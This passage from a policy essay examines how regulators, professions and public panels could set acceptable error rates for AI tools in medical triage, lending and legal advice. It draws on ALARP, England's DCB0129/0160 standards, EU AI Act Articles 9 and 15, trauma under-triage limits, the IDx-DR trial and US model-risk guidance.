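Their way of valuing further tests is still useful. A test is worth paying for only if its result might change which option the firm picks. For 100 images of welds that were not fully penetrated, where the three options cost similar amounts, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because the firm would pick the hybrid anyway. A triage service could likewise spend its testing budget on the kinds of call where the choice between the tool and a nurse is hardest.

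The formula applies to triage with little change, but the hybrid has to be adapted carefully. In the weld example, the inspector sees only the images that the model flagged, and so can remove false alarms but can't catch defects that the model missed. A triage service that copied this would have nurses review only the callers whom the tool would send to hospital. This would prevent needless trips, but the nurses wouldn't catch any of the emergencies that the tool missed. The call-back can catch them because nurses speak to the callers who were told to wait. The assumption that inspectors are perfect would also have to be dropped, since nurses miss emergencies too.

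### England's clinical safety standards

England applies a form of ALARP to health software through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. According to *ALARP in Digital Health* (2018), a guide by the consultancy Safehand, the standards' specifications do not mention ALARP, but the guidance on implementing them discusses it, and the health service's digital body regularly proposed it as the test of an acceptable risk.

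For a triage tool, the manufacturer would list hazards, such as telling someone with a heart attack to wait, and record how it had reduced each one. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the manufacturer must give the resulting safety case to the hospital or clinic, including any controls it expects them to provide. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the tool with its own staff and patients. When the manufacturer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it may be counting on a control that the hospital has to pay for, such as the nurse call-back.

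The standards do not cover every triage tool. Shahidipour says they apply to medical-device software that is part of a health IT system, but not to standalone software. Standalone devices fall under the international standard ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to disclose the remaining risks but not the analysis behind them. A hospital could therefore see the whole safety case for a tool built into its records system, but only a summary for a separate app that does the same job.

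The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, before today's chatbots. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory but saw AI as a serious gap in them. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, but legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

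NHS England held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked 41 questions, including whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether the guidance should extend to AI, and how far to involve patients and the public. None of the questions mentions ALARP or proposes a numerical limit on errors. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and then its approach to revising the standards, so the 2018 versions remain in use.

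### "As far as possible" in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed a stricter rule in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that nobody can follow this rule literally, because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

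Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. The international standard for device makers had treated it as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised European version ruled out economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. One trade publication told manufacturers who wanted to consider economic effects to do so in a separate document. In practice, firms showed that they had met the "state of the art", which was close to showing that they did what other firms did.

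Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have providers weigh costs openly. They borrow four considerations from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. The last explains why nobody sets the speed limit at 5 km per hour. Similarly, a triage tool that sent every caller to hospital would be safe but useless. They also suggest reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise, since it takes cost into account but gives more weight to safety.

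The strict wording has some merit, as they acknowledge. It signals that regulators will not tolerate careless providers, and it appears to spare engineers from making political judgements about acceptable harm. But they argue that those judgements are still made, either by technical standards bodies with little experience of human rights or by whichever large company sets industry practice. Their example is Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted as it tried to keep up with OpenAI. The medical-device history makes this argument fairly persuasive, although advice to hide a calculation does not show how many firms followed it or whether their devices became less safe.

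Article 9 of the Act adopted in 2024 replaced the Commission's wording with a phrase the European Parliament had proposed, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Parliament had also proposed "reasonably judged" and a requirement to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, but that passage of the Act includes neither. Another paragraph limits the article to risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

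The result partly meets the concern of Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other parts of the article brought in reasonableness. Suppose a technically feasible redesign of the triage tool costs £60 million a year and prevents three deaths. A literal reading would require the redesign, while ALARP would probably let the provider decline. The provider might argue that it cannot "reasonably" mitigate the risk at that price, but the text does not specify how much weight to give cost. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15, which covers accuracy, sets a number that would settle the matter.

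### Refused loans and lost claims

HSE's two lines apply only to deaths, and its method needs a value for the harm that a measure prevents. There is no agreed value for the harm of a wrongly refused loan, and no experiment on the model would show what it should be. Suppose a lender could prevent 300 wrongful refusals a year by having staff review borderline refusals, at a cost of £600,000, or £2,000 per wrongful refusal prevented. If a refusal costs the applicant £600 because they borrow elsewhere on worse terms, the review costs 3.3 times its benefit, and the lender can probably decline it. If a refusal costs the average applicant £5,000 because some lose a flat or a business, the review costs less than half its benefit, and the lender must adopt it.

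A lender's decision to decline the review implies a value for a wrongful refusal, just as a cut-off implies a ratio. If "gross" means more than twice the benefit, that value is less than £1,000. Refused applicants could dispute this figure more easily than a claim that the lender has done everything reasonable.

Some legal errors are easy to value in money. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that they have no claim to £4,000 in unpaid wages, and the claim had a 75% chance of success, the worker's expected loss is about £3,000. An eviction is much harder to value. Moving costs and higher rent are only part of the loss, and how much a tenant would pay to avoid eviction depends on how much money they have. HSE avoids a similar problem by using one average figure for every death. A regulator could set an average figure for an eviction, but it would need research like that done on road deaths.

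ALARP can still settle the easy cases without putting a monetary value on the harm. A legal tool could automatically check that every case it cites exists, at a tiny cost per answer, and the check would be justified at any plausible value. The same is true of a lender that could prevent many wrongful refusals by asking for one missing payslip. Such measures may in time become recognised good practice, which is how HSE settles most questions. But without a value for the harm, ALARP doesn't settle how far an organisation must go with expensive measures, such as having a lawyer read every answer.

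Setting an upper limit on errors would not require putting a price on them either. A public authority could rule that no more than a stated share of creditworthy applicants may be wrongly refused, whatever the lender would save, just as HSE sets its limit at 1 in 10,000. But HSE could draw on existing death rates and agreements reached over many years, while lenders do not know how many people they wrongly refuse.

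### Who checks the duty-holder's sums

A duty-holder gains by exaggerating what a measure costs and understating what it prevents, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial AI providers have an interest in doing so. In the triage example, a company might claim that the nurse call-back would cost £8 million instead of £4 million and prevent one death instead of eight. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 0.25 to 4, and the company could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

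British law has several defences against this. The duty-holder has to prove the disproportion, and inspectors or, ultimately, a court can reject its case. HSE does not let it count the price of a "deluxe" measure when a standard one would do, and requires it to subtract savings such as damage avoided. The duty-holder cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use one to justify falling below good practice. The requirement that the disproportion be gross also helps. If inspectors applied a factor of 5, the company would have to distort the call-back's ratio twentyfold to avoid providing it, compared with fourfold under a break-even rule.

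The "reasonably practicable" standard depends on a reviewer who can see the data and tell when an estimate is wrong. HSE's inspectors have long experience of mines and factories, but an AI supplier usually knows far more about its tool's errors than anyone checking it. Even where England already requires safety cases, participants in NHS England's focus groups consistently considered the arrangements for enforcing compliance insufficient.

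Banks are more used to outside scrutiny. Di Francesco and colleagues note that British rules require independent validation of banks' models and hold the banks' boards accountable. Those rules grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks trusted complicated models that underestimated their losses, so a validator may look harder for bad loans than for good applicants turned away. A company that offers a legal chatbot directly to the public may have no regulator that asks for its calculations. It could still publish the measures it decided against, with the cost of each and the number of errors it would have prevented. Tenants' organisations could then dispute the figures.

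## Asking the people who bear the errors

When a legal advice company publishes its calculations, tenants can object only after it has put a value on an eviction. Deliberation involves them earlier, by asking people who could suffer the errors, or who would pay to prevent them, how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of another kind. Their answers can be used in place of the value that ALARP requires, which is often unavailable.

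### How a panel works

To recruit a general panel, the organiser usually writes to randomly chosen households, then selects from those who volunteer so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, ethnicity and income. It pays members because carers and people in hourly jobs would otherwise tend to drop out. If one group is likely to bear more of the harm, the organiser can recruit extra members from it or give it a panel of its own.

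Members then learn about the problem. For a triage tool, they would need to see its test results and learn what happens to people who wait too long and how needless visits affect the hospital queue. They should be able to question a nurse, the supplier and someone whom a triage service has failed.

The organiser should ask members to choose between outcomes that the service could produce, such as 10 more missed emergencies or 1,000 more needless hospital visits. This makes them give something up, whereas most people asked how safe the tool should be will sensibly answer "very". Members should answer privately, both before and after the discussion, so that the organiser can see who changed their mind and confident speakers have less influence on the result.

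The organiser also needs to record disagreement. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* shows one method, used in an online exercise in March 2026. Sixty-two people voted on statements about AI, and software grouped those who voted alike into three clusters. The results show each statement's support overall and in the least favourable cluster. For the statement that schools should teach children to question AI, the figures were 94% and 88%. Whoever sets a limit on missed emergencies ought to know if, for example, it has 70% support overall but only 20% among people with heart disease.

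Most panels only advise. Before the panel meets, the authority that will set the limit should say whether it promises to adopt the panel's answer, to give public reasons for departing from it, or neither.

### How this differs from polls and consultations

The Health Foundation, a British health charity, surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 health service staff in 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). Diversity UK's *Public backs new NHS App but is cautious about AI* reports that 70% of the public would rather have a person check an AI system's output than get a faster result. The preference is clear, but a triage service cannot learn from it how long people would wait for the check, or how many errors the check would have to catch to be worth the wait. Asking people for an acceptable error rate does not solve this problem by itself. The Copenhagen hospital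 staff who would accept errors from AI in 6.8% of cases did not have to say what they would give up to reach that rate.

Consultations collect views from whoever chooses to reply, often organisations with a stake in the outcome. In September 2025 Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose call for evidence drew 761 responses. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Averaging these views would be pointless because the result would depend on how many people from each side replied.

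The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a day-long "stakeholder assembly" where people discussed AI policy with help from experts. The format was deliberative, but an assembly of stakeholders can't show what people with no professional interest in AI would conclude from the same evidence.

### The British workshops of 2026

The Health Foundation was also the Commission's research partner. In March and April 2026, it and the polling company Ipsos brought together about 75 members of the public from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff for three workshops, some online and some in person (Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* gives the number of participants as 78). They heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI, and discussed how regulators should trade off accuracy, speed and fairness.

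Participants' highest priority was accuracy. They valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once accuracy and human oversight were secure. This agrees with the poll, so here deliberation added conditions to people's first reactions rather than overturning them. Participants wanted stricter rules for riskier uses such as diagnosis, lighter ones for administrative tasks, and monitoring of every tool after it was introduced. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes support for AI as conditional on strong safeguards.

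The participants came closest to a limit with a version of the human baseline. According to Ipsos, they generally wanted an AI tool to perform no worse than the clinician concerned would, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If this means a clinician who isn't rushed, it is stricter than the usual baseline, which comes from clinicians working at their normal pace. Suppose the average nurse misses 8% of emergencies in a normal shift and would miss 5% with twice as long for each call. A tool that missed 7% would miss fewer emergencies than nurses do in a normal shift but would still fail the participants' standard. To apply that standard, a service would first have to measure how well unhurried nurses perform.

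The MHRA also paid for a smaller exercise with people whom ordinary panels may under-represent. National Voices, a coalition of English health charities, ran three two-hour online workshops with 26 people in March 2026 and published the results as *Good regulation for AI in healthcare*. Eleven were aged 16 to 25, nine were unpaid carers and six had a learning disability. Charities that work with each group helped run the sessions and adapted them to participants' needs.

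The groups discussed three AI tools: one that takes notes during appointments, one that triages patients and books them in, and one that helps with diagnosis. They were more willing to accept note-taking and other administrative uses than tools that influence triage, diagnosis or treatment. Acceptance depended on the consequences of a tool's errors, whether someone could spot and correct them, and who would suffer. A failure rate measures none of these, so the same people could judge two triage tools differently even if each missed 4% of emergencies, if only one came with a nurse call-back.

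The people with a learning disability wanted clear evidence of safety and a much stricter standard on error than the other groups did. They ruled out some uses of AI in high-stakes decisions and said that a serious mistake could easily destroy their trust. The carers wanted clear benchmarks and a way to stop a system that was doing harm, but disagreed about how much speed to give up for reassurance. The young people worried that an overstretched health service would use AI to take shortcuts. Emma Rigby, who runs the Association for Young People's Health, said in a National Voices announcement that people often assume the young are keen on everything digital, but that the reality is much more nuanced.

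The reported findings of the two exercises include no numerical limit. The organisers had asked about regulation in general, from note-taking to diagnosis, and no single failure rate would make sense for all those uses. But "a much stricter standard" could mean missing 4% of emergencies instead of 5%, or it could mean missing only 0.5%. A triage service would have to ask the same people a narrower question to find out which they meant.

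### Earlier juries, and the gap in credit and legal advice

A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears witnesses over several days and then votes. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator) and health researchers in Manchester held two juries of 18 people each on whether AI should explain its decisions. Jurors chose between more accurate systems that could explain little and less accurate ones that could explain more. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For screening job applications and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme, they gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy.

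The jurors' reasons bear on how strict a limit should be. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant improve the next application or help someone notice that a system is biased. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. People may therefore tolerate a somewhat higher failure rate where an explanation helps them correct or recover from a mistake. But the jurors weighed accuracy against explanation, not missed cases against false alarms, so their votes do not show how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one missed case.

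Other panels have discussed different questions about AI. Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes how 47 people met online four times over three weeks to consider who should decide on access to health data for AI research. They compared leaving the decision to a representative, making it as a group, and letting each person decide for themselves.

There is little comparable work on credit scoring, and deliberation on tolerable errors in AI legal advice seems even rarer. A review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found public concern about AI in decisions that affect people's lives, such as eligibility for welfare benefits. Loans raise similar worries, but general concern does not establish a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals. The 2019 recruitment case is probably the nearest guide, because a refused borrower, like a rejected job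 applicant, can use an explanation to fix a mistake or apply elsewhere.

A lending panel could still use the same method as a triage panel. Suppose its median member thinks one default is as bad as six wrongful refusals, counting the harm to everyone. The lender should then refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 1 in 7, or about 14%, under the cost formula. The lender in the earlier example, which earned 300 on a repaid loan and lost 6,000 on a default, would refuse above 4.8% if it counted only its own losses. The panel's cut-off would require it to lend to someone with a 10% chance of default, and it would lose an average of 330 on each such loan. Other borrowers might have to cover these losses through higher interest rates, or the lender might leave the market. Members should know this before they vote, and some of them should be borrowers who would pay the higher rates.

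For legal advice, the organiser could ask tenants whether they would prefer 10 more wrong answers or 50 more people told to find a lawyer. Their replies would probably depend on whether a free advice line had room for those 50, so the organiser would have to find that out before asking.

### From a panel's judgement to a limit

Suppose the invented telephone service receives 100,000 calls, of which 5,000 are emergencies, and its tool has five settings. Settings 2 and 4 are the original and lower cut-offs from the earlier examples. The service asks a panel of 40 people whether they would accept 200 needless visits to avoid 10 missed emergencies, then repeats the question with 450, 1,000 and 2,500 visits. These are the rates at which the tool can trade one error for the other.

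| Setting | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Extra visits to avoid 10 missed emergencies, compared with the setting above | Members who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 (16%) | 13,000 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 500 (10%) | 19,000 | 200 | 7 |
| 3 | 300 (6%) | 28,000 | 450 | 13 |
| 4 | 200 (4%) | 38,000 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 5 | 100 (2%) | 63,000 | 2,500 | 6 |

A member who accepts 450 extra visits but refuses 1,000 has chosen setting 3. When members are ranked by strictness, the 20th and 21st both choose this setting, so the panel's median limit is 6%. Setting 3 would also win head-to-head votes against setting 4, by 22 to 18, and setting 2, by 31 to 9. The median is a better guide than the mean here because one person who would accept a million extra visits to avoid 10 missed emergencies could greatly raise the mean.

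The service should publish the spread as well. The middle half of the panel chose limits of 4% or 6%, nine members would accept 10% or more, and six wanted 2%. If the service announced only that "the panel chose 6%", it would hide that nearly half the members wanted a stricter limit.

It should also publish the trade-off behind the limit, which is how many needless visits panel members would accept to avoid one missed emergency. The median member accepts at least 45, but not 100. If a better tool could cut missed emergencies from 6% to 3%, with 30 extra visits for each one avoided, that member would want the change. The service could tighten the limit to 3% without calling the panel back, because the tool would have improved while people's view of the harms stayed the same.

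The questions should also include numbers high enough to show where people would stop. In the bowel-scan study described earlier, the median patient accepted the most false alarms on offer, so the researchers could not tell what that patient's limit was. In the triage example, the six members at setting 5 might have accepted 10,000 visits. This doesn't affect the median, but it would matter if the service wanted to know how far the strictest members would go.

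### How much a small panel can show

Forty people are too few to estimate the median precisely. In the example, 18 of the 40, or 45%, chose a limit of 4% or lower. Even if they were a random sample, the true share in the population could be from about 30% to 60%. If it were above 50%, the median limit would be 4% instead of 6%. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 75 people and about 3 with 1,000.

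The problem is worse for small groups. If six randomly chosen people with a learning disability all wanted a stricter standard, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least about 61% of such people agreed. The National Voices participants came through charities rather than a random draw, so unanimity among six of them would be even weaker evidence.

The usual reply to the complaint that 26 people cannot represent the country is that a panel is for finding out what people conclude, and why, once they understand the choice. This is a good reply, since their reasons can be sound whatever their number, but it doesn't help much when the panel has to produce a figure. A service could run several panels with the same evidence and compare their medians, or put the final questions to a larger sample with a short version of the evidence. If the panel chose 4% and the larger sample chose 10%,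 the service would at least know that the difference wasn't due to chance, and could look at what the panel had learned.

### Who writes the question

An organiser can influence the answer by choosing the witnesses and the wording. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described it as letting 400 people die.

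This can easily happen in triage. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 1 in 50 missed emergencies ends in an avoidable death and that crowding causes one death for every 10,000 needless visits. Then a choice between 100 missed emergencies and 10,000 needless visits is also a choice between two deaths and one. Someone who thinks 10,000 needless visits is far too many might readily accept one death to prevent two. The wording in terms of deaths also leaves out harms such as anxiety, wasted time and disability from missed emergencies.

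The organiser can test for the effect by giving each half of the panel a different wording, then showing everyone both sets of answers and asking again. If the gap remains, the published spread should include it. People with opposing interests, such as the supplier and a patients' group, can also check the evidence before the panel sees it. In the bowel-scan study, slides on the harms of false alarms changed some participants' minds, which is some evidence that information matters. But those slides stressed one side, so the change could reflect better understanding or pressure. Slides on the harms of a missed cancer might have moved some people back.

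Representatives of the National Commission helped design the Health Foundation's workshops and could watch the sessions in person. That probably made the findings more useful to the Commission, and an outside charity and a polling company still ran the research. This kind of involvement would be riskier if participants were setting a numerical limit. A health service short of hospital beds would have an obvious reason to describe needless visits vividly, so it should not write the questions alone.

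### Members who will never face the harm

A panel that matches the population will consist mostly of people unlikely to suffer the errors. About 2% of people in Britain have a learning disability, so a random panel of 75 would include one or two of them. Most members of a lending panel might never have been refused a loan, and they can underestimate the harm even after discussing it carefully.

The evidence suggests that people's position affects their answers. The people with a learning disability wanted a stricter standard on error than the young people and the carers, and patients in the bowel-scan study accepted far more false alarms than professionals did. This is a reason to recruit the people most at risk separately, as the MHRA did, and to report their answers next to everyone else's.

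The people who bear the errors should not necessarily set the limit alone. Someone with heart disease gains a lot from a low cut-off, while someone who lives two hours from a hospital without a car may suffer more from a needless trip. A panel of refused borrowers would understand the harm of wrongful refusals but might give too little weight to people who got loans and then couldn't repay them. The service gets a better picture if it recruits people affected by each kind of error, not only the more dramatic one. If the people most at risk choose a much stricter median limit than the rest, the service could also spend money on them directly, for example by having a nurse call back everyone with a known heart condition.

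### Advice that nobody has to follow

An authority can consult a panel and still do what it had already planned. The British evidence looks encouraging at first. In *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the government promised that the MHRA "will act on the recommendations of the Commission". The Commission's chair and deputy chair write in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that public dialogues, surveys and other evidence influenced their recommendations. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

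But the promise covered the Commission's recommendations, not the panels' findings, and the Commission could choose what to take from those findings. The overlap between the findings and the recommendations is also weak evidence that the panels had influence. Workshop participants wanted continuous monitoring of AI tools, but so did health professionals and the technology companies that met the Commission, so the Commission might well have recommended monitoring without asking the public. Stronger evidence would be a case where the regulator adopted something that the public wanted and companies opposed. A strict numerical limit on missed emergencies could be such a case.

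A health service could keep the final decision but promise in advance either to set the limit within the range chosen by the middle half of the panel, here 4% to 6%, or to publish its reasons within three months. If it then chose 8% because the hospital had no room for more visits, patients would know that the shortage of beds had raised the limit, and by how much.

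## Limits fixed by a regulator or profession

A health service that consults a panel still chooses its own limit, so one city might tolerate missing 4% of emergencies and another 8%. A regulator or professional body can instead set one limit for everyone before a system is used. Such limits are rare for AI. The most useful precedents are a limit that American surgeons set for trauma care and the targets for the first AI system that US authorities allowed to diagnose patients without a doctor.

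### The 5% figure in trauma care

When an injured patient is coming by ambulance, the hospital has to decide whether to call its full trauma team. The American College of Surgeons, a professional association, publishes limits for both possible errors. Under-triage, where a severely injured patient doesn't get the full team, should stay below 5%. Over-triage, where the full team is called for someone with lesser injuries, should stay below about 25% to 35%. According to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss study, the College tightened these limits in 2014 from its 2006 figures of 5% to 10% for under-triage and 30% to 50% for over-triage.

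The 5% limit is a compromise between missed injuries and over-triage. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* explains that some mistakes are unavoidable because ambulance crews decide while symptoms are still developing. The College treats missed injuries as the more serious error, since over-triage uses staff and money but does not directly endanger the patient.

A profession's standards can acquire legal force. The American College of Surgeons uses its own standards to verify trauma centres (*ACS Committee on Trauma Releases New Standards*, 2022). Pennsylvania law requires the foundation that accredits the state's trauma centres to write standards that, with few exceptions, at least comply with the College's guidelines (Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation, 2026).

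Few places meet the 5% limit without high over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch authorities allow 10% under-triage, and that no inclusive trauma system meets either limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%. At the Swiss hospital, under-triage was 20%. It would have been 4.6% if staff had applied the hospital's criteria correctly, but over-triage would then have been about 87%.

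### Five per cent of what?

The usual formula for under-triage in trauma care makes the 5% limit much looser than it sounds. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, studied five Swedish hospitals before and after they changed their rules for calling the trauma team. Under the old rules, the results were:

| | Severely injured | Less severely injured | Total |
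|---|---|---|---|
| Full team called | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| No full team | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |

The usual formula divides the 50 missed patients by all 1,037 who did not get a full team, which gives 4.8% and meets the limit. But only 93 patients were severely injured, so the hospitals failed to call a full team for 54% of them. The over-triage rate looks high because 71% of full-team calls were for patients with lesser injuries, but only 10% of all patients with lesser injuries got a full team.

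Under the new rules, hospitals called a smaller team for far fewer people with minor injuries. Those who no longer got a team were left off the trauma register, so the number of registered patients without a full team fell to 551. The hospitals now missed 39 of 79 severely injured patients, or 49%, which was slightly but not significantly better than before. By the usual formula, however, under-triage rose to 7.1% (39 of 551), above the 5% limit. Adding about 230 people with minor injuries to the register would have brought the rate back to 5% without helping any patients.

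The formula would be useless for the invented telephone service, where 50 of 1,000 callers have an emergency, because a tool that told all 1,000 to wait would have an under-triage rate of exactly 5%. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* notes similar criticism of the formula where most injuries are minor, and divides by the number of severe cases instead. That measure is better, but a hospital that switches to it can't simply keep the 5% limit. Linder and colleagues point out that nobody has defined an acceptable level for the new measure.

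Researchers have already applied the figure to AI. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot made by their employer, the health technology company Verily, in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. They found no authoritative limit for remote advice to adults, so they set one of 5% for urgent cases, based partly on the College's guidance. But they calculated the rate as a share of urgent cases, which made their limit far stricter than the one trauma centres face.

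The chatbot missed 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and failed. Passing required the upper end of its 95% confidence interval to be below 5%, which allowed at most 11 misses (2.7%). On the 312 urgent cases where all five reviewing physicians agreed, it missed only 3 and would have passed easily. A regulator that wrote only "below 5%" would let the supplier choose the formula, the cases and the allowance for chance.

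### The eye test that had to beat 75%

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a clinician also reading the images.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the manufacturer-funded trial behind the decision. With input from the FDA, they set goals for the system to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). As failure rates, these goals allowed it to miss up to 15% of cases and raise false alarms for up to 17.5% of the other patients.

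The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, but it did not have to prove that the system met those goals. The system found 173 of 198 patients with the disease, and its adjusted sensitivity was estimated at 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%). The true sensitivity could therefore be below the 85% goal, though almost certainly not below the 75% floor.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the goals to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Enrolment matters because a higher minimum sensitivity requires a larger trial. The researchers needed 149 patients with the disease to have an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75%, assuming it was actually 85%. A minimum of 80% would have required about 530 by the same kind of calculation. Since about a quarter of participants had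 the disease, the trial would have needed over 2,000 people instead of 900. The number of patients the company could recruit therefore helped determine what rate of missed cases the trial could rule out.

Human performance gives some reassurance about the floor. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

The result also depends on how unreadable images are counted. The system could not assess 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 counted as missed cases, sensitivity would be about 83%, below the goal. Leaving them out is reasonable if clinics retest or refer such patients, as the FDA instructs, but much less so if the nearest specialist has no appointments.

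The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity and report confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for either measure. In a 2023 trial of a successor device, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the researchers again set the endpoints with the FDA's input. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study of a smartphone tool, describes 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs that the FDA "mandated". Those figures had begun to look like a standard, though they were targets chosen for one trial, partly because of its size.

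### Banks that set their own thresholds

US banking regulators let banks set their own limits on model error and do not suggest values. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their 2011 advice on managing models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They advise banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, and to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if its errors persistently exceed the bank's "established performance thresholds".

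The SR 26-2 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. One bank could review its credit model when defaults run 10% above forecast, and another could wait until they are 50% above, without either departing from the guidance.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are mostly a bank's own problems, such as losses and errors in its accounts. This definition fits wrongful refusals poorly, because a bank managing its own risk would have little reason to count the applicant's loss. In the earlier lending example, a wrongful refusal cost the lender 300 and the applicant 600. Anti-discrimination law restricts how refusals may differ between groups but does not cap the total.

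The agencies reasonably argue for flexibility because a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. A mortgage lender with wealthy customers should expect fewer defaults than a lender to people with thin credit records. If a regulator capped both at the same default rate, the second lender could comply by refusing more people, many of whom would have repaid. This is a good reason not to set a single limit on defaults, but it doesn't explain why banks need not estimate wrongful refusals at all.

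SR 26-2 covers ordinary credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a plan to request information about banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative systems. If they do, each bank will have to devise its own test and pass mark.

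### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to keep performing consistently. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. The list also covers AI that helps courts interpret the law, but generally not a chatbot that answers a tenant's legal questions.

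A declared figure is useful but weaker than a limit. If a supplier states that its triage tool misses 4% of emergencies and a hospital finds that it misses 7%, the hospital can hold the supplier to the 4%. But a supplier that honestly declares 15% may also comply, unless someone can show that 15% is not "appropriate".

These duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems on the Act's high-risk list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one purpose of the delay was to make sure companies have the necessary technical standards before the duties apply. Those standards could eventually give "appropriate" a more exact meaning.

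### Legal advice: complaints, conditions and liability

Regulators of legal services usually control who may give advice, but have rarely limited how often that advice may be wrong. Utah came closer than most to measuring errors. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies not owned by lawyers, including software providers, could offer legal services. The office running it tracks the number of complaints of harm relative to the number of services delivered.

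It looks for three kinds of harm: people getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. Together, these cover both missed cases and false alarms.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often an AI system gives wrong advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 10% are wrong. If 1 in 500 people who get a wrong answer notices and complains, there will be only 20 complaints, or one for every 5,000 answers. A low complaint rate might mean that the advice is good or that clients can't recognise bad advice. Experts would have to check a sample of answers to find out which.

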